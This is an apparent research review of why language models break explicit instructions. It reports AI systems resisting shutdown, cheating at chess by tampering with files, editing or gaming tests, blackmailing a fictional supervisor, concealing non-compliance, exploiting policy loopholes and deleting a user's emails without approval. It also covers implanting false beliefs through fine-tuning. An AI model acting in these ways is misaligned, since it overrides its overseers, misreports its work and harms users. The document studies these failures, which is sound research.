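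An experiment confirms that a model's apparent past behaviour affects its compliance. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, gave four older Gemma and Llama models an instruction followed by up to 49 turns of conversation. The researchers edited all the earlier replies to follow the instruction in one version and to break it in another. All four models complied more often after replies that followed the instruction, and much less often after replies that broke it. The instructions included requirements, such as starting each reply with "Indeed", and bans, such as never using the letter "y". The main results pool the two kinds, so they don't show whether earlier replies affect compliance with bans as strongly as compliance with requirements.

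Similar effects occur outside instruction following. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) varied what came before a fixed question and found that a Llama model tended to repeat earlier refusals and flattery. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. Larger models were more prone to this, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not.

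The debugging experiment can't show whether the decline is due to diluted attention or copying, as the researcher concedes. A better test would put the model at turn 25 of a conversation in which every earlier reply had followed all the rules. If the model still used bullet points, diluted attention would be the better explanation. If it mostly avoided them, the decline would be largely due to copying.

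Under either explanation, misreading "never" is unlikely to have caused the decline, because Mistral obeyed the ban in 73 percent of trials at turn 5 and the wording was the same at turn 25.

### Repeating the rules

The researcher recommends repeating the bans before compliance drops below 50 percent, which happened at about turn 7 for Qwen and turn 11 for Mistral. Both estimates are rough, and Mistral's could be anywhere from turn 5 to turn 17. According to the abstract, repetition restores compliance, but none of the three conditions repeated the rules, so the advice is an inference from the decline.

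In *SEQUOR* (2026), models had to follow a constraint over a 50-turn conversation, and their average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last. When new constraints replaced the old ones partway through, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then often fell faster than before. A new instruction can therefore work well late in a conversation, at least for a while. Repeating an old rule may work less well, because the conversation may already contain replies that broke it.

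*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested reminders more directly by having a second model check each reply and, when it found a clear violation, add a warning that named the broken constraint. The average adherence score rose from 2.42 to 2.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2.71 to 2.95 for a Llama model, but did not change for a Qwen model. Models still recalled constraints better than they followed them.

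### An instruction that disappeared

When a session's record nears the maximum length a model can process, most agent software has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. This step, called *compaction*, can remove a rule altogether.

In a well-known case from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without asking. Yue explained that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026).

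Some retellings exaggerate the damage. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a speaker who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. But the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, in a message reproduced in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

The explanation of the cause rests on Yue's account, to which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it. The published reports do not include the summary that OpenClaw wrote. Her explanation is plausible because the agent had followed the same kind of instruction for weeks on the smaller inbox, which also makes it unlikely that the agent had misread "don't".

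One of the agent's replies seems to contradict Yue, but it doesn't show that the agent still had her instruction while it was deleting emails. Yue reminded it that she had told it not to act without approval and asked whether it remembered. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have given that answer even if the instruction had been missing during the deletions.

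The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent new messages saying "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything". The reports don't establish whether the model received them while its commands were running. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which works when the message is simply "stop".

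### Re-creating the inbox incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested Yue's explanation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and an inbox of 460 emails. They instructed the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. After about 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the record into a summary, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going".

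The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. These were 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the rule (8 percent) and 28 of the 75 in which the summary left it out (37 percent). The 8 percent figure is uncertain because those 25 sessions came from only five summaries.

The researchers then repeated the 100 continuations from the same summaries, but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. This reduced the number of sessions with prohibited deletions from 30 to 13, a drop of 57 percent.

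A missing rule cannot explain the remaining 13. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, the agent asked for confirmation while it was already deleting. Both agents behaved as if they knew they needed approval, so a misread "don't" is an unlikely explanation in these cases too.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether compaction, the shortening of an agent's record, leads to violations by itself or only when it removes the rules. Agents that could take a forbidden action never did so with the full record or with a shortened one that kept the rules. When the shortened record omitted the rules, they took the action 87 percent of the time.

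### Are bans easier to lose?

Summaries lose many bans, but negative wording does not seem to be the reason. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 36.8 percent of the instructions about what not to do or touch and 35.9 percent of those about how to work, but only 6.2 percent of those about what to build.

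Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 15 invented rules. Summaries least often kept the category made up entirely of requirements, such as searching the web before every answer. They more often kept bans on disclosing or accessing information, such as never writing down the user's phone number.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without knowing which files to leave alone. It can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but a rule about how to behave may exist only in the conversation.

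The losses add up over a long session. In another test by Salle and colleagues, the task came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the prompt for each summary included an instruction to keep constraints. The average number of rules omitted varied widely between models, with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

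Wang and colleagues found that a rule was also more likely to survive compaction when the user had stated it at several points, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions. Storing the rules separately was more reliable. The researchers had a small model collect lasting instructions from the user's messages and attach the list to each summary. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent.

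### Telling a lost instruction from a misread one

The most direct check is to look at the text the model had when it broke the rule. If the rule was missing, the model could not have misread it at that point. Agent developers can make this check possible by saving every summary.

If the text is not available, the timing of violations can help distinguish a lost rule from a misread one. A model that loses a rule in compaction should break it only afterward, whereas a model that misreads a rule can break it from the first turn. In the test with rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules could not have started it.

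An experimenter can also restate the rule and leave everything else unchanged, as Wang and colleagues did. This should prevent violations that occur because the model lost the rule, but not those that occur because it misread the rule, since it would presumably misread the same words again. The test is imperfect because the restated rule is also more recent, which may help a model that still had the rule but gave it too little weight.

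A question that gives away the answer, as Yue's did, can't show whether the agent still has the rule. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) uses a neutral request to "list all active instructions or constraints you have been given". An agent that leaves out the approval rule has probably lost it, and one that lists the rule as permission to delete has misread it. If the agent lists the rule correctly and still deletes emails, neither loss nor misreading explains the deletions well.

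## Training on text that says a claim is false

Most of the negations and bans discussed so far were in a model's input, but developers also train models on text containing negations, such as a false story with a warning attached or an example of bad behaviour marked as something to avoid. In *Negation Neglect*, published in May 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues found that models trained on such text often learn the story, and sometimes the behaviour, as if the warning were missing.

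### Ed Sheeran's gold medal

The researchers invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook, and that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. For each claim they generated about 10,000 documents that treated it as true, such as Reddit threads on whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. They then continued training a finished model on these documents, a process called fine-tuning.

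Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Believe It or Not* that this method can make a model use a false fact when it writes code or makes estimates, and defend the fact in an argument. They also noticed that a disclaimer at the top of each document did little to prevent this.

Mayne and colleagues used stronger warnings. They began and ended every document with several sentences stating that the content was false. One warning, which Penman (2026) quotes in *Epistemic Goggles*, calls the story "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". In a stricter version, they also put a denial directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

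The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate copy for each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim. The *belief rate* is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
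| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |

The warnings prevented only about 4 percent of the rise in belief, and the stricter version gave a similar result. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model. Other labels worked no better. When the documents described a claim as fiction, or as having a 3 percent chance of being true, the smaller Qwen model's belief rate rose from 12 percent to over 97 percent.

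### Reading a document and training on it

The last row of the table shows that the model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the documents in its prompt. The rate of 15.3 percent is still above 2.5 percent, perhaps partly because of contextual entrainment, in which any word that appears in the prompt becomes more probable in the output.

The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is uneven, because 10,000 documents are far more than a prompt usually holds. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically emerged only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. But the amount of text does not seem to be the only difference. In their tests on Llama 3.3 70B, a persuasive prompt could get the model to use a false fact in ordinary tasks, but the model often abandoned it when told to scrutinise its beliefs or when another model argued against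 it. Beliefs from fine-tuning mostly survived these challenges, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a matching difference inside Qwen3-8B. They used a refinement of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words appeared clearly when the prompt contained a false fact, but not when they had trained the model on it.

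Training can also change how a model treats its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about roughly 10,000 false facts. They put each document's fact in a special tag before the text. When the tag later contained new false facts, the model answered simple questions as if those facts were true, without citing the prompt, 86 percent of the time, up from 9 percent before training.

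### Negation inside the sentence

In one of two attempts to make the negation more effective, Mayne and colleagues added the true version of events, such as that Noah Lyles won the race. This lowered the belief rate to 39.9 percent. The more plausible claims remained the most widely believed.

The other method worked much better. The researchers wrote new documents that put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." Belief rates for the two claims they tested this way were 0 and 7 percent.

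The 7 percent rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still filled blanks with "dentist", much as BERT completed "Birds cannot" with "fly". When the researchers did not train the model to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6 percent. A model can therefore learn a negation correctly and still associate the name with the denied fact.

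### Misconduct marked as wrong

The researchers also tested whether a warning stops a model from learning a behaviour. They generated conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, and began each one with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. They trained models on these texts as plain documents rather than in the chat format. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same conversations without the warning, and on conversations with good behaviour.

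They then asked three kinds of questions. Some matched the misconduct in the training data. Others came from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The rest tested for dangerous everyday advice.

Mayne and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B-A3B became misaligned about as often as the copy trained without warnings, most clearly on questions close to the training data, though they did not find this in every model. Ivanov (2026), in *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, gives a milder account of the same results, placing misconduct rates between those for unmarked bad examples and those for good ones. In a later comment, Ivanov put the strength of the effect at roughly 20 to 80 percent, compared with over 90 percent for factual claims. The warnings therefore seem to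 have reduced misconduct more than they reduced belief in false claims, while still leaving a good deal of misconduct.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), an earlier experiment, gives exact rates for a different behaviour. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a mix of clean code and code with security flaws, then had the model write programs for new requests.

| Training text | Outputs with the flaws |
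|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The difference between marked and unmarked code could be due to chance. But the rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per row, and a sample that small could easily fail to show a real benefit of 15 points. The model trained on marked code had also learned to write the warning together with the flawed code, and included it in every output, whereas the models in *Negation Neglect* asserted the claims without the warnings.

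Labelling examples as bad can work when the examples are in the prompt. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky advice and then asked it unrelated questions. Misaligned replies were about 30 percentage points more common when the prompt presented the advice as the assistant's own answers than as documents to consult. Financial advice labelled as negative examples had no such effect. Several other models showed no difference between the two presentations.

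### Why training favours the claim

Fine-tuning on documents trains a model to predict each token. A model that has learned the story of Sheeran's victory will predict its details better, whether or not a warning precedes them. In "Sheeran did not win", the negation is one of the tokens the model must predict right after the name, so learning the sentence includes learning the denial. Penman suggests that the warnings' small share of the tokens may also matter, but this can't be the whole explanation, because belief in the claim stayed high when denials surrounded every mention of it.

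Mayne and colleagues tested whether training can produce a model that predicts the documents but still denies the claim when asked. They used the smaller Qwen model and the claim about Vesuvius. In the first phase, they trained the model on the documents, which repeatedly denied the claim, together with answers to 150 questions about it. The original model had generated these answers, so they denied the eruption or did not mention it. The trained model learned to predict the documents and continued to reject the claim.

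In the second phase, the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone. Belief rose quickly.

In the first phase, the model's average prediction error on new documents of the same kind had fallen from 2.00 to 1.12, the same level reached by training without the extra questions. Denying the claim therefore did not measurably worsen the model's predictions, yet the model did not keep denying it. The researchers conclude that models are biased towards representing such claims as true, and that training can produce a model that represents them as false, but this does not last as training continues. They do not explain where the bias comes from.

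They later described a short, unpublished experiment. They put a paragraph stating the claim in the user's message and the document in the reply, then trained the model to predict only the reply. The model did not come to believe the claim at all. This may be because it could use the paragraph to predict the document without storing the claim in its weights.

### Objections and replications

Some readers objected that if models generally ignored such labels, they would believe Harry Potter was real. The researchers replied that many other texts make clear that he is fictional. They also recalled an unpublished test that mixed equal numbers of documents that asserted a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence itself. The models' belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero. Ordinary pretraining data may contain enough direct denials to have the same effect.

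Others suspected the fine-tuning method, which trained only a small set of added weights. The results were stable when the researchers varied the number of added weights, but they did not try training the whole network. They also don't have a clean example from ordinary training data. In rough early experiments, models sometimes repeated findings from retracted scientific papers, even though they could identify the papers as retracted when asked about them directly. Copies of the papers from before the retraction could explain this if they were in the training data.

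Another objection was that a denial can be evidence for a claim, since people rarely deny things nobody has suggested. But "Sheeran did not win" is also a denial, and models learned it correctly.

Penman repeated part of the experiment on Qwen3-8B, using the Sheeran and dentist documents and two other sets. The table gives the percentage of answers that identified the content as fictional.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
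|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with warnings | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Documents without warnings, edited weight updates | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

The warnings did not consistently help. In the last row, a separately trained program adjusted each change to the model's weights so that the model would treat the content as fiction. Its success shows that even this small model can learn a story and learn that it is fictional at the same time.

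Some of the measured belief may come from the model becoming more credulous in general. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that training a finished chat model on synthetic documents can make it more likely to treat unrelated invented things as real. After training on documents about an AI's hidden habits, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent. The researchers then trained the model's pretrained version on five of the claims from *Negation Neglect* and transferred the weight changes to the chat model. This avoided 73 percent of the shift toward treating unrelated invented things as real, while belief in the five claims was 82 percent instead of 93 percent. Most of the belief in the claims therefore does not depend on a general increase in credulity.

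In *inoculation prompting*, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*, developers add a request for bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the model shows less of that behaviour when the request is absent. Ivanov asks why this often works fairly well, given that it also relies on a model learning that some text applies only in a certain context. A member of the *Negation Neglect* team suggested that the added request mainly limits the spread to other behaviours, whereas negation neglect concerns what the training text itself contains. This explanation would fit the finding that warnings failed most clearly on questions close to the training data, but nobody has tested it directly.

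Markers can also work better when training shows the model what to do without them. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model on hazardous answers that follow a special token and on refusals of the same questions without it. The hazardous answers remained dependent on the token. Similarly, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that a learned marker limited the spread of misalignment from risky advice but let harmless features, such as answering in German, carry over. Mayne and colleagues paired their warnings with such contrasting examples only in the first phase of the Vesuvius test, when the model kept denying the claim.

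### When it could explain a broken ban

Negation neglect comes from changes to a model's weights during training, so reading a ban in a prompt cannot cause it. If an agent deletes files minutes after reading "Do not delete files", the failure has another cause, though earlier training could have made it more likely by raising the agent's base tendency to delete files.

Enkhbayar's rates show how much this could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a ban divides the odds of writing flawed code by 7.4, the effect of lowering a logit by 2. The untrained model's rate would fall from 16.7 to about 3 percent, but the rate for the model trained on marked code would fall only from 76.7 to about 31 percent. Enkhbayar tested safety instructions in the prompt and reports no effect, but the only starting rate given for that test is 7 percent, which left little to reduce.

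Negation neglect could also matter if a ban appeared only in the training text. A developer might train a model on examples of misconduct marked as forbidden and assume that it has learned a rule. If the model then copies the misconduct, it may seem to be defying a rule that it never learned. A model told not to spread false claims may also repeat one from a training document labelled false, because it now treats the claim as true.

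To establish any of this, a developer would have to find the marked examples in the training data and train a second copy of the model without them. If the second copy did the forbidden thing less often when the prompt contained no ban, the examples had raised the model's base tendency to do it. If it also broke the ban less often, the examples had contributed to the violations. A third copy, trained on the same examples without their warnings, would show whether the warnings made a difference. Outsiders can't run these comparisons on commercial models because they lack the training data and the means to repeat the training.

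## Models that broke an explicit instruction

The best-known cases of language models breaking an instruction come from experiments on shutdown, cheating and blackmail. Weak handling of "not" explains few of them well, and in some the instruction contained no negation at all. Four tests help to judge each case:

- **Positive wording.** If models still break a rule that contains no negation, such as a request to allow shutdown, they cannot have misread a "not".
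- **Comparison with no ban.** If the ban makes the act rarer, the model has probably not mistaken it for a request.
- **Restating the rule.** A model that states a ban correctly and then breaks it has understood it, at least while reasoning.
- **Several steps.** The priming of a word does not predict a series of different commands that all serve one goal.

A model that suppresses a prohibited behavior too weakly can still look the same as one pursuing its own aim, so the tests are better at ruling out misreading and priming than at identifying the cause.

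### Told to allow shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises results in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when given no instruction about it. The models broke no explicit rule in these runs, and they had a reason to continue, because the user had asked them to solve problems.

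Palisade then told the models to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Because the instruction was positive, difficulty with "not" cannot explain Grok 4's violations. Palisade did not publish results for the same instruction worded as a ban, so we cannot calculate the excess fraction (the share of violations that disappears under positive wording). Even if Grok 4 had resisted every time under a ban, the excess fraction would have been only 28 percent.

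Grok 4 responded very differently to other positive wordings, which shows that a model can be very sensitive to how a rule is worded even when negation plays no part. When the instruction explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, the model still resisted 67 percent of the time. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", resistance fell to 2 percent, 70 points lower than with the first positive wording. By comparison, the commenting rule that began with "Never" lowered Claude Sonnet 5's compliance by 54 points.

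### Two instructions in conflict

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined why models resist in a similar environment. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version of the instructions and counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning.

| What the user's first message said about shutdown | Complied at once |
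|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

This measure is stricter than Palisade's. In many of the runs in the first row, the model did no more than submit its answers early or save them. Some apparent refusals were attempts to obey, because the model treated issuing no command as the way to accept shutdown. The last two versions therefore also told it how to comply.

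In the second row, 16 percent of runs failed even though the instruction was positive. In some of these runs the model looked around the file system, and in others it interfered with the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning after the warning and found that, whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the maths task or at least save its progress. It was weighing two instructions from the same user, and nothing in this account suggests that it had misunderstood the shutdown instruction.

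The researchers tested this explanation by returning to the original instructions but removing the conflict, asking for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. With no failures in 1,000 runs, Gemini's true failure rate is probably below about 0.3 percent, though only for this environment and these prompts. Both OpenAI models also stopped resisting with the clarified instructions. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well when Google DeepMind tried them.

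Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. A commenter on the report partly disagreed, arguing that the model had worked out that avoiding shutdown is useful for finishing a task, and that this reasoning would apply to almost any goal. On this view, a clear instruction outweighed the reasoning without removing it, and developers cannot prohibit every harmful act that might be useful to a model. One of the investigators replied that a narrow version of this reasoning, in which the model protects the particular task it was given, is enough to explain the results. People at Palisade have also attributed the resistance mainly to a drive to complete tasks.

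The dispute matters for predicting what future models will do. But both sides agree that the model resisted because shutdown would have stopped its work, and neither explanation depends on how models process negation.

Finishing a task may not be the only motive. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human behaviour or have a general aversion to harming other agents. The habit of finishing tasks is a poor explanation if protecting another model does nothing for the model's own task.

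### "Allow" and "don't avoid"

A 2025 adaptation of Palisade's shutdown test comes close to comparing matched positive and negated instructions. Researchers condensed the test's conversation into a single message and added either "Please allow yourself to be shut down" or "Please don't avoid shutdown". A language model then judged whether the reply tried to prevent the shutdown.

OpenAI's o1-preview did so 61 percent of the time with no added sentence and less than 5 percent with either version of the sentence. Both the negative and positive wordings cut attempts by more than 90 percent. The exact rates needed to calculate an excess fraction are not public, and the fraction would mean little with so few violations left.

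The results for o3 are harder to interpret because it most often gave a stray number or another reply that neither continued the task nor clearly resisted shutdown. Both sentences reduced clear attempts to prevent shutdown, but only the negative one, "Please don't avoid shutdown", made o3 much more likely to continue the task as normal. If poor handling of "not" had caused the resistance, the negative sentence should have done worse than the other one.

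The setup was artificial because the models could only describe or propose actions in one reply, not carry them out. The same researchers tried a more realistic version with a different task and no remaining problems to finish. In that version, o3 tried to prevent shutdown in at most 27 percent of runs without the added sentence, and rarely with either wording of it.

### Told not to cheat

The same group adapted another of Palisade's experiments, in which a model has to beat a chess program that is too strong for it. The model can cheat by tampering with the files that run the game. Unlike the shutdown adaptation, this one let the model take up to 20 steps. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model tried to cheat.

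| Sentence added to the task | o3 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 16 |
| "Please don't cheat." | 12 | 0 |
| "Please don't modify the board." | 25 | 4 |
| "Please don't manipulate environment intentionally." | 16 | 2 |
| "Please win at all costs." | 76 | 41 |

All three bans made cheating much rarer, so both models responded to them as prohibitions. "Please don't cheat" cut o3's attempts by about five sixths. The figures exclude runs in which a model hinted at cheating or planned it but didn't try it. Such runs made up 10 percent of o3's runs without a ban and 24 to 40 percent of those with one, so in some runs the ban may have stopped o3 from trying to cheat but not from considering it.

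The ban on modifying the board was the least effective for o3. It prohibited only one way of cheating, but the judge counted any form, so some of the 25 percent judged to be cheating may have obeyed the literal instruction. Naming a particular way of cheating may also have primed o3 to cheat, but this result doesn't establish that.

None of the sentences is a positive request for fair play, so an excess fraction can't be calculated from these results. They show, however, that o3 sometimes cheated despite an instruction it had evidently registered. The attempts took several steps. In one run, o3 examined how the game worked, concluded that it was unlikely to outplay the program, and looked for another way to win. Priming by a word in the prompt does not explain such a sequence, and the model cheated most often when no ban had mentioned cheating.

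### A ban that did not help

In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that o3 often cheated on research engineering tasks. One task was to make a model-training program faster without changing its result. In nearly every attempt, o3 took a shortcut that avoided the training. METR tried several changes to the prompt, but none helped much.

An engineer who repeated the experiment on a small scale got the same result. O3 cheated in all ten runs with the standard prompt. The engineer then added a sentence that ruled out the shortcut and ended with "you need to train your own model," but o3 still cheated. Missing the negation probably doesn't explain this on its own, because the second half of the sentence was a positive instruction to do the real work.

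A warning in the prompt that cheating would lead to disqualification worked better, with o3 cheating in three runs out of ten. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs. The warning contains no "not", and it names cheating, which priming would have made more likely. But it also added a consequence. If o3 was trying to get a good score, the threat of disqualification made cheating a bad way to do so, which fits the explanation that the model had followed another aim in the broad sense.

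A ban on cheating was more effective when the group that adapted the chess test turned METR's task into a single exchange. Without the ban, o3 proposed cheating in 98 percent of runs. It did so much less often when told not to cheat or bypass the task, with the shortcut given as an example. In this version the model only had to write a plan and the code, whereas METR's version let it run the code and see its score. Being able to work towards a score may have strengthened the model's tendency to cheat.

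A 2026 METR report describes one AI system that broke a requirement and another that broke a ban. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an internal OpenAI model was told to use particular software, did not use it, and concealed this. An Anthropic agent cheated although the programmer had told it not to. The OpenAI case shows that a model can break an explicit instruction even when it is not worded negatively. Two incidents are too few to show which kind of failure is more common.

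### "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS"

Programmers check software with tests that compare its results with the expected ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the written description of what the software should do. An agent that followed the description would fail the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated. The *cheating rate* is the share of these impossible tasks that an agent passed.

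Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on 103 short programming problems. All four ended with "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS." The table gives the cheating rates for three of the prompts.

| Other instructions in the prompt | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the specification and pass all tests | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow the specification | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow the specification; if a test is flawed, stop and explain; do not shape the code to pass the tests | 1% | 33% |

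The rates above 85 percent in the first two rows mostly or entirely reflect violations of the demand to follow the specification, which contains no negation, rather than violations of a ban. In this experiment the models saw the tests as text in the prompt and had no tools, so they had no test file to modify. They cheated by writing code that satisfied the tests and contradicted the specification.

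The strictest prompt contained the most negation and worked best. It also told the model to stop and explain, gave it something else to do, and made clear that passing was not the goal. The experiment did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear whether the extra ban caused the improvement. Still, the result shows that GPT-5 can obey a prompt with two bans almost perfectly.

In a second set of 349 tasks from larger software projects, agents had tools and could edit the test files, so these tasks showed whether they would obey the ban on doing so. Under a version of the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the tasks with directly contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 percent. Not all of this cheating broke the ban. For the Claude models, more than 79 percent of it consisted of editing the tests, which suggests that Claude Opus 4.1 broke the ban on about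 two fifths of the tasks. GPT-5 used each of four methods, including editing the tests, in more than 14 percent of its cheating, which suggests that it broke the ban on between 8 and 31 percent of the tasks. These estimates are rough because the figures on methods combine two versions of the agent software.

Every prompt included the ban, so nobody knows how often the agents would have edited the tests without it. The ban might have prevented most of the edits, made no difference, or given the agents the idea. No prompt used a positive version, such as "Leave the tests exactly as they are", so the excess fraction can't be calculated either.

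Other results make it unlikely that the models cheated mainly because they misread the instruction. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop work and ask for a person's help when they found an error in the task. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. An agent that had taken "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS" as a request to modify them would have had no particular reason to ask for help. The option had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, so the argument is weaker for that model.

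The agents also tended to explain why an edit was justified. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed one test's expected result and argued in a comment that the original expectation made no sense in Python. The comment shows that the agent was correcting what it took to be a mistake, but not whether it still had the ban in mind.

### Obeying the letter of a ban

Some models got around a ban in ways that required reading it accurately. In ImpossibleBench, the OpenAI models often left the tests unchanged and found other ways to pass them. Zhong and colleagues note that these workarounds can technically comply with the ban on modifying tests. The workarounds still broke the instruction to follow the specification.

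In a customer-service test with a policy against certain modifications, Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to make the change the customer wanted. The blog thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour disappeared when the policy explained that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route, direct or indirect.

A model that overlooked the negation would have made the forbidden change directly. Claude instead treated the direct route as forbidden and looked for another. The clearer policy worked because it broadened the ban. Rewording the ban as a requirement might have left the same loophole.

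### Blackmail without a ban

Anthropic's blackmail experiment, published in June 2025, is often cited together with the shutdown tests. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

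Nobody had told the model not to blackmail anyone in that version, so it broke no explicit instruction, and a ban could not have given it the idea. It combined facts from different emails into a conditional threat, taking several steps toward one purpose. Trouble following prohibitions was not a cause, whether that purpose was survival or the goal assigned in the prompt.

Anthropic then added explicit instructions against harmful conduct, which made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. As in the chess test, the comparison with no ban suggests that the models took the ban into account but sometimes broke it. Anthropic did not test positively worded instructions that demanded the same conduct, so the excess fraction is unknown, and some of the remaining blackmail could be due to the negative wording. But the models had already chosen blackmail without any ban, so it is more likely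 that the instructions did not fully overcome an existing tendency.

### Cheating rates in 2026

Anthropic now tests some models on impossible tasks both with and without an instruction against cheating, a comparison that ImpossibleBench lacks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates, in percent.

| Test | Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
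|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3 | 3.8 |

The instruction reduced Claude Mythos Preview's cheating by 47 percent on the coding problems and by 71 percent on the computer tasks. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated only slightly less on the coding problems and cheated more on the computer tasks.

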